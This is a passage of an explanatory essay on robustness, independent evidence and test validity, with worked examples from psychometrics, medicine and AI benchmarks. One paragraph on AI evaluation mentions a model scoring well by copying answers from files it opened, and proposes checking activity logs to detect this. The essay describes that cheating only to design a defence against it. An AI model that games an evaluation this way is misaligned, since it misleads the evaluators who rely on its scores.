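Many philosophers have assumed that measures are independent enough if they rely on different instruments, materials or theories. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this ontic independence and argue that it is not sufficient. We can safely multiply likelihood ratios if the measures have conditional independence. This means that once we know whether the finding is real, the result of one measure tells us nothing more about the result of another. If *H* is the finding and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two results, then:

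P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = P(*E*₁ | *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *H*)

The same has to hold if *H* is false.

Stegenga and Menon show the difference with an invented murder case. Half of the suspects come from La Jolla, in California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. This happens even though the hair and blood tests have nothing in common, because the dependence is in how the traits occur together among the suspects.

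In real research, a more familiar problem is that different measures share a step. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had discovered a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which they saw in several species with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think that mesosomes were an artefact of how researchers prepared the samples. The two kinds of microscope worked on different principles, but both could show the same artefact because it was created before the samples were viewed.

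A finding can be true even if all the tests supporting it share a step. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. Critics replied that all six tests used samples purified in the same way, and that a trace of protein in the samples could be the real cause. The critics were right that the tests shared this weakness, but the substance was DNA.

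Not every shared assumption is a problem. Two instruments may both depend on the theory of optics, but that theory is so well established that an error in it is not a serious explanation for their agreement. Stegenga and Menon worry about shared assumptions that could reasonably be wrong. They also concede that researchers often cannot tell whether their measures are conditionally independent.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected the movement was peculiar to the plant they came from, but other kinds of pollen moved too. Another possible explanation was a vital force in living matter, but powdered minerals also moved, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Other researchers changed the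 liquid, the container and the lighting, and the movement continued. Einstein explained it in 1905 as the effect of moving molecules in the liquid, and Perrin later cited the long series of experiments in support.

These experiments were far from independent. Most of the set-up stayed the same, and even if molecules were not the cause, seeing one kind of pollen move would have been a good reason to expect the next kind to move. Schupbach argues that the experiments were persuasive because each one could rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. A new measure is useful in this way when we would expect a positive result if the finding is real, but a negative one if the rival explanation is correct.

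The table shows how this works with invented probabilities. Each figure is the previous one multiplied by the chance of seeing movement under that explanation. Each number in the bottom row is the figure for molecules divided by the column total.

| Explanation | At the start | Several kinds of pollen move | Then one more kind of pollen moves | Or mineral powder moves instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
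| Molecules | 0.20 | × 0.9 = 0.18 | × 1 = 0.18 | × 1 = 0.18 |
| Vital force | 0.40 | × 0.9 = 0.36 | × 1 = 0.36 | × 0 = 0 |
| Anything else | 0.40 | × 0.3 = 0.12 | × 0.5 = 0.06 | × 0.5 = 0.06 |
| Probability of molecules | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Testing another kind of pollen barely raises the probability, while testing the mineral powder nearly triples it. The gain is large because the vital force explanation was plausible at the start and fit the pollen results well. Ruling out a far-fetched explanation would have raised the probability much less.

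Stegenga and Menon accept much of Schupbach's criticism, but they maintain that conditional independence is one good account of independent evidence, because it guarantees that agreement adds at least some support. The two views are compatible in practice, since we can use conditional independence to work out how much support agreement adds if there is no shared error, and Schupbach's account to decide what to do if we suspect there is.

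Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, reach a conclusion close to Schupbach's. They treat triangulation, the social scientist's term for studying one thing by several methods, as reasoning from data back to what caused the data. They think it is valuable because each method can control for the likely errors and biases of the others. Two methods can therefore be worth combining even if they have a lot in common, as long as they do not share the errors that researchers have most reason to worry about.

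### Objections and replies

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that Levins's models cannot be independent, because he requires them to share a biological assumption. They also objected that agreement among models cannot be empirical evidence about nature, because it is not an observation.

Schupbach's account addresses the point about independence. If a second model drops a suspect simplification and still gives the same result, the result does not depend on that simplification, however much else the models share. The account also helps with the complaint that models are not observations, because once we know that a result follows from the shared assumption, any observations that support the assumption also support the result. But this works only if the models cover a good range of the reasonable simplifications,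 which the twelve models of group selection did not.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, also answer critics who say that models are rarely independent in the way the argument requires. They had argued earlier that only the errors from the simplifications need to be independent. Harris (2021) replies that even this requirement is too strong. Suppose we already know that a result is true of the real world, but not why. If we then learn that one model gives this result, we have more reason to expect it from another model with the same core assumption. The models are therefore not conditionally independent, even if their simplifications have nothing in common.

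These objections do much less damage to agreement among measurements, because a second measurement of the same patients is a new observation.

Agreement also adds no support if the individual measures are uninformative or misleading. Stegenga and Menon require each measure to support the finding on its own, so a positive result must be more likely if the finding is real than if it is not. If three measures each show an effect half the time whether or not it exists, three positive results leave a prior probability of 0.5 unchanged. If a positive result is less likely when the effect is real (0.3) than when it is not (0.4), three independent positive results lower that probability to 0.30.

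It can be hard to know whether a measure passes this test. Wimsatt quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell's complaint that researchers have only other imperfect measures to check theirs against. But the test is not very demanding. A measure that detects only 20% of real effects is still useful if it gives a false alarm in just 5% of cases where there is no effect. Its likelihood ratio is 4, better than the 2.7 in the main example.

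Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many models. Suppose a climate model implies that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 2 °C. A second model represents cloud formation in an incompatible way and gives the same result. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that the second model rules out the rival explanation that the first model's result came from how it handled clouds.

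Harris replies that it depends on whether the difference in the clouds matters:

- **If it matters,** at most one of the models can be right for the right reasons. "The warming is real and both models detected it" is then impossible, so it cannot be the explanation that the agreement supports.
- **If it does not matter,** the models were bound to agree. There was never a rival explanation for the second model to rule out.

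Someone who does not know whether it matters must be in one of these two situations, so Harris concludes that Schupbach's account cannot help them either.

This last step is open to question. A person who is unsure can give some probability both to "both models detected real warming" and to "the result depends on the first model's clouds". The second model's agreement would then rule out the rival explanation, as Schupbach describes. But this may mainly show that the models are either both right or both wrong, which is little reason to believe in the warming. Harris's worry about what the agreement proves therefore remains, even if the argument against Schupbach is not conclusive.

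Harris gives an example of how agreement among models could still raise confidence without Schupbach's account. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, but not which one. The more people name the same suspect, the more likely the witness is among them. Suppose there are ten people in the room and five equally likely suspects, and everyone except the witness guesses at random. As long as nobody has named anyone else, the probability that a suspect is guilty rises from 0.20 to 0.28 when one person names them, to 0.60 when five people do and to 0.92 when nine do.

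For climate models, the equivalent is that at least one model in the group is good enough and that the others do not share a bias. Climate scientists have to argue that their group includes such a model, whereas the detective knew there was a witness in the room.

### Choosing a second measure

Researchers should identify the most plausible way their first measure could be wrong, then choose a second measure that would give a different result if the first were wrong in that way. How different the two measures look is a poor guide to this choice. Light and electron microscopes look very different, but they shared the step that produced the mesosome. Brown put mineral powder in the same water as the pollen, a small change that ruled out a major rival explanation.

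A worse measure can be the better choice if it avoids a shared error. Suppose researchers have one positive result from the main example, so the probability is 0.73, and can add one more measure. A second positive raises the probability to 0.77 if the new measure is just as good as the first but moves with it 60% of the time. It raises the probability to 0.82 if the new measure is independent and is positive 60% of the time when the effect is real and 35% of the time when it is not. Even an independent measure that is barely better than chance, with rates of 50% and 40%, does about as well as the good measure with the shared error.

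In an antidepressant trial, patients may guess from the side effects that they are taking the real drug and report feeling better for that reason. A second questionnaire for the same patients would probably have the same problem. Records of days worked would be a cruder measure of depression but would depend less on what patients choose to report. Measures can also agree because they share a format, and the psychologists Campbell and Fiske devised a test for this problem in 1959.

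With AI systems, the easiest second measure to add is usually another scoring rule for the same answers. This can reveal errors in the scoring, but not cheating, since copied answers do well under any rule. To test for copying, evaluators could give credit only for tasks on which, according to the activity log, the model never opened a file containing the answers. A capable model that had not copied would still do well, while one that had copied nearly everything would score close to zero.

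## How can one tell whether two measures capture the same thing?

Two measures probably capture the same thing if they agree with each other more closely than with measures of other things, and if a shared format does not explain the agreement. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because they rarely have a perfect measure of anxiety or reasoning to check a new test against. Most of their methods rely on correlations, and some psychologists doubt that correlations can ever be enough.

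### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the standard approach in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. An employer can check a hiring test against applicants' later performance, but a psychologist cannot check an anxiety test in this way, because no single behaviour defines anxiety. They proposed testing the predictions that follow from a theory of the construct, in this case anxiety. Such a theory connects the construct to other constructs and to observations through a set of laws, which they called a nomological network.

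In their invented example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that it correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. An ambition test should have correlated with career aims, so anxiety is now the better explanation.

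The correlation with the existing questionnaire is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that measures of the same construct agree. The negligible correlation with career aims is evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different constructs agree less. A test can lack either kind of validity. In 1936, R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence whose parts included memory for faces and sense of humour. Three of these parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental ability, so the results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

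Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the correlation alone cannot show whether the problem is in one test, the other test or the idea of the construct. The older measure is not automatically the better one. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted early thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. But thermometers gave much more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, so people stopped treating touch as the standard.

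*Validity of Psychological Assessment* treats all the evidence about a test, from the content of its items to the social consequences of using it, as part of construct validity. Messick argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. A written science test may measure knowledge well for fluent readers but poorly for people who struggle with the wording. This is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can also make a test too easy, as when the answer options contain clues. The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct.

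*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) also holds that researchers validate an interpretation or use of the scores. More ambitious claims need more support. To claim that an AI system answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, an evaluator needs a fair sample of those questions and accurate scoring. To claim that the system reasons well, the evaluator also needs evidence that the questions require reasoning. A well-supported interpretation does not automatically justify a use, such as letting the system give legal advice.

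### A matrix of abilities and formats

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that every test combines a construct, which they called a trait, with a method of measuring it. People's scores can differ because of either. To separate the two, researchers need to measure at least two constructs, each by the same two or more methods. The resulting table of correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

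Here is an invented matrix for two abilities, each tested in two formats. The figures in brackets are the reliabilities of the four tests.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response | Knowledge, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Reasoning, free response | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.70) | |
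| Knowledge, free response | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske recommend four checks:

1. Tests of the same ability in different formats should correlate substantially. Both pairs correlate at 0.45, which is moderate evidence of convergent validity.
2. These correlations should be higher than those between tests that share neither ability nor format. They are, since 0.45 is higher than 0.30.
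3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different abilities in the same format. They are not: the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.70 and the two free-response tests at 0.55.
4. The abilities should show the same pattern of relationships in every format. This check needs at least three abilities, because with two there is only one relationship and so no pattern to compare.

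The third check fails because of a method effect, which is agreement between measures that comes from their shared format. Someone's multiple-choice reasoning score predicts their multiple-choice knowledge score better than it predicts their free-response reasoning score.

We can estimate the size of the method effect by comparing how strongly the same two abilities correlate within one format and across formats. Reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.70 when both tests are multiple choice but at only 0.30 when the formats differ. The abilities are the same in both cases, so the multiple-choice format seems to add about 0.40. The free-response format adds about 0.25. Comparing 0.70 with 0.45 would not isolate the method effect, because both the ability and the format change. If reasoning and knowledge were very closely related, two tests in the same format could correlate at 0.70 without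 any method effect.

The matrix also shows how much of each score comes from the ability if we further assume that a score is the sum of an ability, a format effect and random error, that these parts are unrelated, that the two format effects are unrelated to each other, and that all four tests reflect their abilities equally strongly. Under these assumptions, the ability accounts for 45% of the variance in the multiple-choice scores, the format for 40% and error for 15%. The correlation between reasoning and knowledge themselves is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67.

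The format effects may be related in practice. If both formats use long, wordy questions, for example, good readers will do better on all four tests, which will raise every correlation in the table, including the 0.45. Campbell and Fiske therefore trust the gap between 0.45 and 0.30 more than the 0.45 itself.

Real matrices are often worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, who measured schoolchildren's character with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The children seem to have formed a general opinion of each classmate and applied it to every trait.

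What counts as a method depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with every statement, is a nuisance in a questionnaire about politics but the construct itself for a researcher who wants to measure it. Campbell and Fiske made the same point by regrouping Thorndike's data. The tests did poorly as measures of social intelligence, but when Campbell and Fiske treated vocabulary as the construct and social content as one of two methods, the two vocabulary tests correlated at 0.47, higher than any pair of tests that shared neither vocabulary nor type of content.

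Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, treat both dimensions of Campbell and Fiske's matrix as equally meaningful. Their example uses data on 18,047 students and crosses five constructs, including interest and achievement, with five school subjects. They measure each of the 25 combinations with several indicators, remove the estimated measurement error from the correlations, and test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons for statistical significance. Researchers using the original method judged raw correlations by eye, so an unreliable test could look like a test of something else.

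### Correcting for unreliability

Random error makes two measures agree less than the things they measure. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

Here *r* is the observed correlation and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If two tests correlate at 0.56 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.56 / √0.56 = 0.75. Unreliability therefore explains only part of the disagreement between the tests, and they would not rank people identically even without random error.

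The formula comes from classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Errors that are unrelated to anything else leave the covariance unchanged on average, but they increase both standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks to √(*R*₁ × *R*₂) times the correlation between the true scores.

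We can use the correction to check whether unreliable tests explain the failures in a matrix. Kelley and Krey's word-association measure of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28, which would weaken any correlation with it. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two measures of courtesy from 0.13 to 0.27, but it also raises the correlation between classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty from 0.74 to 0.91. Unreliability was therefore a problem in that study, but not the main one.

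The correction removes only random error, so it can make a method effect look like strong evidence that two tests measure the same construct. In the invented matrix, it raises the correlation between the two multiple-choice tests from 0.70 to 0.82. A researcher who had only those two tests might conclude that reasoning and knowledge are almost the same ability.

A poor estimate of reliability also distorts the corrected correlation. If the reliabilities in the first example were 0.6 and 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 1.02, which is impossible. Parsons (2022), in *Exploring reliability heterogeneity with multiverse analyses*, found that reliability estimates can vary widely with routine decisions about cleaning the data. One dataset came from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell out a different colour. Parsons processed the reaction times in 288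 ways, varying choices such as the cut-off for slow responses. In one session, the estimated reliability ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. If the task correlated at 0.40 with a measure whose reliability was 0.8, the corrected correlation would range from 0.47 to 0.59 across those estimates.

Researchers also have to choose the right kind of reliability. Parsons's median estimate for the Stroop task was 0.76 for consistency within the first session but 0.56 for stability over three to four weeks. The lower figure is right if the construct is a lasting trait and the researchers took the two measures weeks apart. If they took both on the same day, the lower figure would overcorrect, because a person's state that day affects both scores.

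For AI systems, the assumption of random error is doubtful. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that an AI model's performance shifts systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. A model that does poorly with a particular phrasing may do so on every run. Repeating the test would then give consistent scores and a high estimate of reliability, and the correction would not remove the error caused by the phrasing.

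The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 50 test takers, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.56 runs from about 0.33 to 0.73. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, even if we treat them as known exactly, gives an interval from 0.45 to 0.97, which includes both a modest relationship and a nearly perfect one.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. In the simplest version, there is one factor, and each test has a loading, which is its correlation with that factor. The correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6:

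| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | 0.72 | | |
| Test 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| Test 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Researchers see only the correlations and have to infer the loadings from them. For example, the square of Test 1's loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The squared loading is also the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. Here the average share is 57.5%, and a factor that accounts for this much of the variance in a varied set of tests is often called a general factor. The rest of the variance comes from random error and whatever is specific to each test.

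The correlations also show whether one factor is enough. If it is, splitting four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same product however the tests are split. Pairing Test 1 with Test 2 and Test 3 with Test 4 gives 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.30, and the other two splits, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, also give 0.30. Now suppose Tests 3 and 4 are both multiple choice and correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42. The first product rises to 0.43 while the others stay at 0.30, so the general factor alone can't explain why those two tests agree so well. With real data, researchers have to allow for chance differences between the products, and the number of factors is partly a matter of judgement.

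Factor analysis can show that tests share a factor, but researchers have to interpret what that factor is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities share a large factor, and who interprets it as skill with words. If a block-arranging puzzle with mimed instructions then turns out to load heavily on the same factor, the researcher has to revise that interpretation, even though the loadings of the original tests may hardly change.

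Researchers can also fit a model to a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with a factor for each construct and a factor for each method. Marsh and colleagues report that the most natural version of this model often fails to produce a usable solution, even with simulated data designed to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable, but they restrict the method effects, for instance by assuming that the methods are unrelated. Experts disagree about which version to use.

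### Item response theory

Item response theory works with individual questions instead of total scores. In a common version, the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aθ* − *b*))

The test taker's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If *a* = 1, a test taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. Researchers estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

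As Jo and Wilson point out, two AI models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates. Take a test of two questions, both with *b* = 0, where the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second 0.5. One AI model answers only the first question correctly, and another only the second. Both score 50%, but the most likely ability is 0.86 for the first AI model and −0.86 for the second. Success on the second question is weak evidence of ability because less able test takers also do fairly well on it. In the one-parameter item response model, every question has the same discrimination, so two test takers with the same number of correct answers to the same questions always get the same estimate.

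To find out whether two tests capture the same ability, researchers can fit the model twice, once with a single ability for both tests and once with a separate ability for each. They then check which version better predicts answers left out of the fitting. If the version with separate abilities predicts clearly better, the tests probably measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used this comparison, along with the logic of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, to study 56 AI benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*.

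The statistical model assumes that answers to different questions are conditionally independent, given the test taker's ability. Questions about the same passage can break this assumption, because someone who misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Phrasing can break it too. If a test taker handles one style of question badly, scores on the questions in that style will rise and fall together, and a researcher may mistake the style for an ability.

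### Measures whose parts need not agree

Factor analysis and item response theory are designed for reflective measures, in which the construct causes the responses. If depression causes both poor sleep and low mood, questions about sleep and mood should correlate, and a question that correlates with none of the others is probably a bad one.

In a formative measure, the parts make up the construct. The usual example is the Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborn babies. They give 0 to 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, then add up the points. Each sign is included because it matters medically. The signs may well correlate, since a lack of oxygen affects all of them, but the score would be just as useful if they did not. Dropping heart rate because it correlated poorly with the other signs would make the parts more consistent,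 but the total would summarise the baby's condition less well.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that correlations among the items of a test support its validity only if the theory of the construct predicts them. High consistency can even lower validity. A depression questionnaire that asked ten times about sleep would be very consistent but leave out most symptoms of depression.

It is not always obvious which kind of measure an AI benchmark is. Bean and colleagues mention "agentic capabilities", which may require a system to recognise what the user wants and to produce output in a particular structure. If an evaluator defines the construct as the combination of these skills, a low correlation between them is not a problem. But the total score hides which skill is missing, so Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each one separately. Two formative measures can also share a name but include different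 parts or weight them differently. Comparing their contents is the best way to find this out, because the totals can correlate highly even when the measures differ in these ways.

### Can correlations show what a test measures?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. It argues that researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores, instead of following the standard approach of studying how the attribute relates to others.

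Correlation does not always show whether two measures respond to the same thing. Two good thermometers in a room at a constant temperature will give uncorrelated readings, because only their random errors vary. Conversely, if larger AI models are better at both reasoning and recalling facts, a pure test of reasoning and a pure test of recall could correlate at 0.95 across models despite measuring different things. The difference would appear only when somebody built a model with excellent recall and poor reasoning.

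Defenders of construct validity can reply that they have always relied on more than correlations. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take the test, since a low score in mathematics means something different if students keep misreading the questions. They also recommended experiments, such as checking whether coaching that raises test scores also improves schoolwork. Messick thought that directly studying the processes behind people's answers might be the most illuminating evidence. This narrows the disagreement about research methods, but the two sides still disagree about what "valid" means. Hood (2009) explains in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of instruments, while Messick treats it as a property of inferences from scores.

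Correlations cannot prove a causal claim, but they can also count against one. If reasoning strongly affects scores on two tests, and the test takers differ in reasoning, the scores should normally correlate, unless a second attribute raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other. A very low correlation after correction for unreliability is therefore good evidence that at least one of the tests does not mainly measure reasoning. A high correlation is weaker evidence that both do, because a shared format or the size of the models may also explain it.

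Another reply, suggested by Kane's account, is that many uses of a score do not depend on a hidden attribute. Someone who needs to know how often a model answers tax questions correctly does not have to decide whether "tax reasoning" exists. But this reply does not help someone who claims that two different tests capture the same ability. On Kane's own principle, such an ambitious claim needs more support, including some account of how the ability produces both scores.

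Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, questions the view of some supporters of the causal definition that validity is unconditional. On a test of mathematical word problems, for example, differences in mathematical ability may cause most of the differences in scores among fluent readers, while differences in reading cause most of them among people still learning the language. It is therefore hard to say whether the test is valid without specifying who is taking it.

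Some critics think the main problem is that researchers rarely test construct validity properly. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complained that the term had become a "catch-all category" for difficult problems. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach but observes that few psychologists follow their advice to estimate how valid a measure is. In Cronbach and Meehl's example of such an estimate, a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the researchers' definition of creativity excludes, so at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a practical problem that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share is therefore between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the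 test "valid".

Evaluators of AI systems can often study causes more directly than psychologists can, because they can change the questions freely and run the same model again. To check whether the answer options in a multiple-choice test contain clues, they could show the model the options without the question. A score well above chance would mean that they do. To check whether two tests both measure reasoning, evaluators could add steps to the problems in each while keeping the required facts the same, and then make the facts more obscure while keeping the steps the same. If scores on both tests fell when steps were added but not when the facts were made more obscure, that would be evidence that both depend on reasoning, even if every model in the sample had similar scores and the correlation between the tests was close to zero.

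## What follows when measures disagree, or when only some are reported?

When two outcome measures disagree, the right conclusion depends on the cause. If the cause is random error, researchers need more data. If a treatment helps in one way and harms in another, somebody has to decide which effect matters more. Readers can look for the cause only if they see both results, but researchers often publish only some of the outcomes they measured.

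### Five causes of disagreement

When measures disagree, the first cause to rule out is noise. Suppose a drug improves scores on one depression scale by 0.25 standard deviations and on another by 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the larger effect is statistically significant, but the gap between them is 0.15. If the estimates correlate at 0.5 because they come from the same patients, the standard error of the gap is also 0.10. Chance often produces a gap of 1.5 standard errors, so this is little evidence that the scales disagree. Researchers should test the gap directly instead of comparing the significance of the two effects.

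Measures may also disagree because one has a floor or ceiling. If most patients already have the best possible score on a scale, it can show little improvement, while a harder scale may show a clear benefit. Researchers can check how many scores are at the limit, then repeat the comparison among patients who had room to improve when the trial began. They should not select patients by their final scores, because the treatment may have affected those.

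Measures can also apply different thresholds to the same scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a drug improves everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations. If half of the placebo group meet the definition of recovery, 62% of the drug group will. If the definition is so strict that only 2% of the placebo group meet it, about 4% of the drug group will. The gain is 12 percentage points under the lenient definition and 2 under the strict one, yet researchers using the strict one could report that the drug doubles the recovery rate. Researchers can check for this by trying several thresholds on the underlying scores.

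The measures may capture different constructs, as the depression and anxiety questionnaires did in Halladay and colleagues' study of teenage drinking. Two signs of this are items that differ in content and a correlation between the measures that stays well below 1 even after correction for unreliability.

Finally, the measures may disagree because the treatment really does improve one outcome and worsen another. In that case, the pattern should recur in new patients, a higher dose will often increase both the benefit and the harm, and better measures will not remove the disagreement.

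### Why counting votes is a poor rule

Accepting a finding because most measures support it is unreliable, since a majority can be weaker evidence than a single positive result. In the earlier example of independent measures with an 80% detection rate and a 30% false-positive rate, one positive result raised the probability of a real effect from 0.50 to 0.73. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29, so two positives and one negative have a combined ratio of 2.67 × 2.67 × 0.29 ≈ 2.0, which gives a probability of 0.67. If the negative result comes from a much better measure, one that detects 95% of real effects and has a 5% false-positive rate, the probability falls to 0.27, even though two of the three measures still support the finding.

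Counting significant results also works badly when each measure is likely to miss the effect. If an effect is real but each measure has only a 40% chance of detecting it, a majority of five independent measures will be significant 32% of the time. With fifteen measures the figure falls to 21%, so adding measures makes a majority count more likely to miss the effect. Pooling the estimates makes detection more likely as measures are added, because the pooled estimate becomes more precise.

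### Is conflicting evidence the normal case?

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, objects that philosophers praise agreement between methods although real evidence is usually discordant. Stegenga calls the discordance inconsistency when results contradict one another, and incongruity when they are so different in kind that researchers need further assumptions to compare them. For example, an experiment on mice and a mathematical model do not give results in the same terms.

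Stegenga uses the example of how influenza spreads. Clinicians tended to believe that it spreads only by close contact, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and hospital staff almost never caught it without giving close care. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air. They cited mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane, where investigators mapped the cases by seat. Health officials had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. British guidance cited the "balance of evidence" without explaining how the different kinds were weighed. Stegenga concludes that robustness is "worse than useless" in such cases, because the variety of evidence created the problem.

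The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin recommended gathering more data by independent methods, but Stegenga answers that this may only add another conflicting result. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, uses examples from clinical research to defend the value of robustness even when results conflict. One reason to agree is that a conflict can suggest what to test next. For example, influenza may travel through the air mainly in closed, badly ventilated spaces. That would explain both the aeroplane outbreak and the clinicians' experience, and researchers could test it by varying the ventilation.

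Bayes' theorem also gives a principled way to combine conflicting results, such as the two positives and one negative in the example. But it requires error rates for each kind of evidence, and nobody had those for clinical experience or the aeroplane outbreak. Stegenga's objection is therefore strongest against broad scientific hypotheses. It is weaker against outcome measures in a trial, because researchers can often estimate each measure's reliability and say in advance which outcome matters most for the decision.

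How often measures conflict is an empirical question, and Stegenga acknowledges that one example cannot settle it. In Moore and Demeyere's study of stroke patients, the results on all 16 measures were in the same direction.

### A substitute outcome that misled doctors

Researchers often use a substitute outcome, or surrogate, when the outcome they care about is rare or takes years to appear. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its investigators randomised only patients whose irregular heartbeats had been suppressed by one of the drugs, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate.

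After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. More recordings of the patients' heartbeats would only have added results in favour of the drugs.

Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but this did not mean that suppressing them would prevent it. The drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and probably provoked more dangerous rhythms. A substitute outcome is trustworthy only if it captures most of the treatment's effect on the real outcome. The best evidence for this is a series of trials in which the treatments with larger effects on the substitute also had larger effects on the real outcome. Even then, a new drug may have a side effect that the earlier ones did not.

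### The dispute over teenagers and screens

The psychologist Jean Twenge argued in 2017 that smartphones were seriously harming teenagers. Scientific American reported that she relied partly on Monitoring the Future, a large American survey. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed the same survey, another American one and Britain's Millennium Cohort Study, which together covered 355,358 adolescents, and concluded that the link between technology use and well-being was tiny.

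Orben describes the analysis in a thesis chapter, *Improving Transparency*. The well-being outcomes included yes-or-no questions about suicide, ratings of self-esteem, and a 25-item questionnaire that parents filled in about their children. Technology use included television, games and owning a computer as well as social media. A specification curve of the defensible combinations showed a negative association that explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which Orben judged probably too small to justify a change in policy. With samples this large, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant.

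Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* that the analysis understated the harm. One criticism of the 0.4% figure is that the share of variation explained shrinks faster than the association itself. A correlation of 0.20 is twice as strong as one of 0.10 but explains four times as much of the variation (4% against 1%). The correlation behind the 0.4% figure is about 0.06. Critics also cite a study by Kelly and colleagues, who used the same British survey and found that clinical levels of depressive symptoms were twice as common among heavy users of social media as among non-users.

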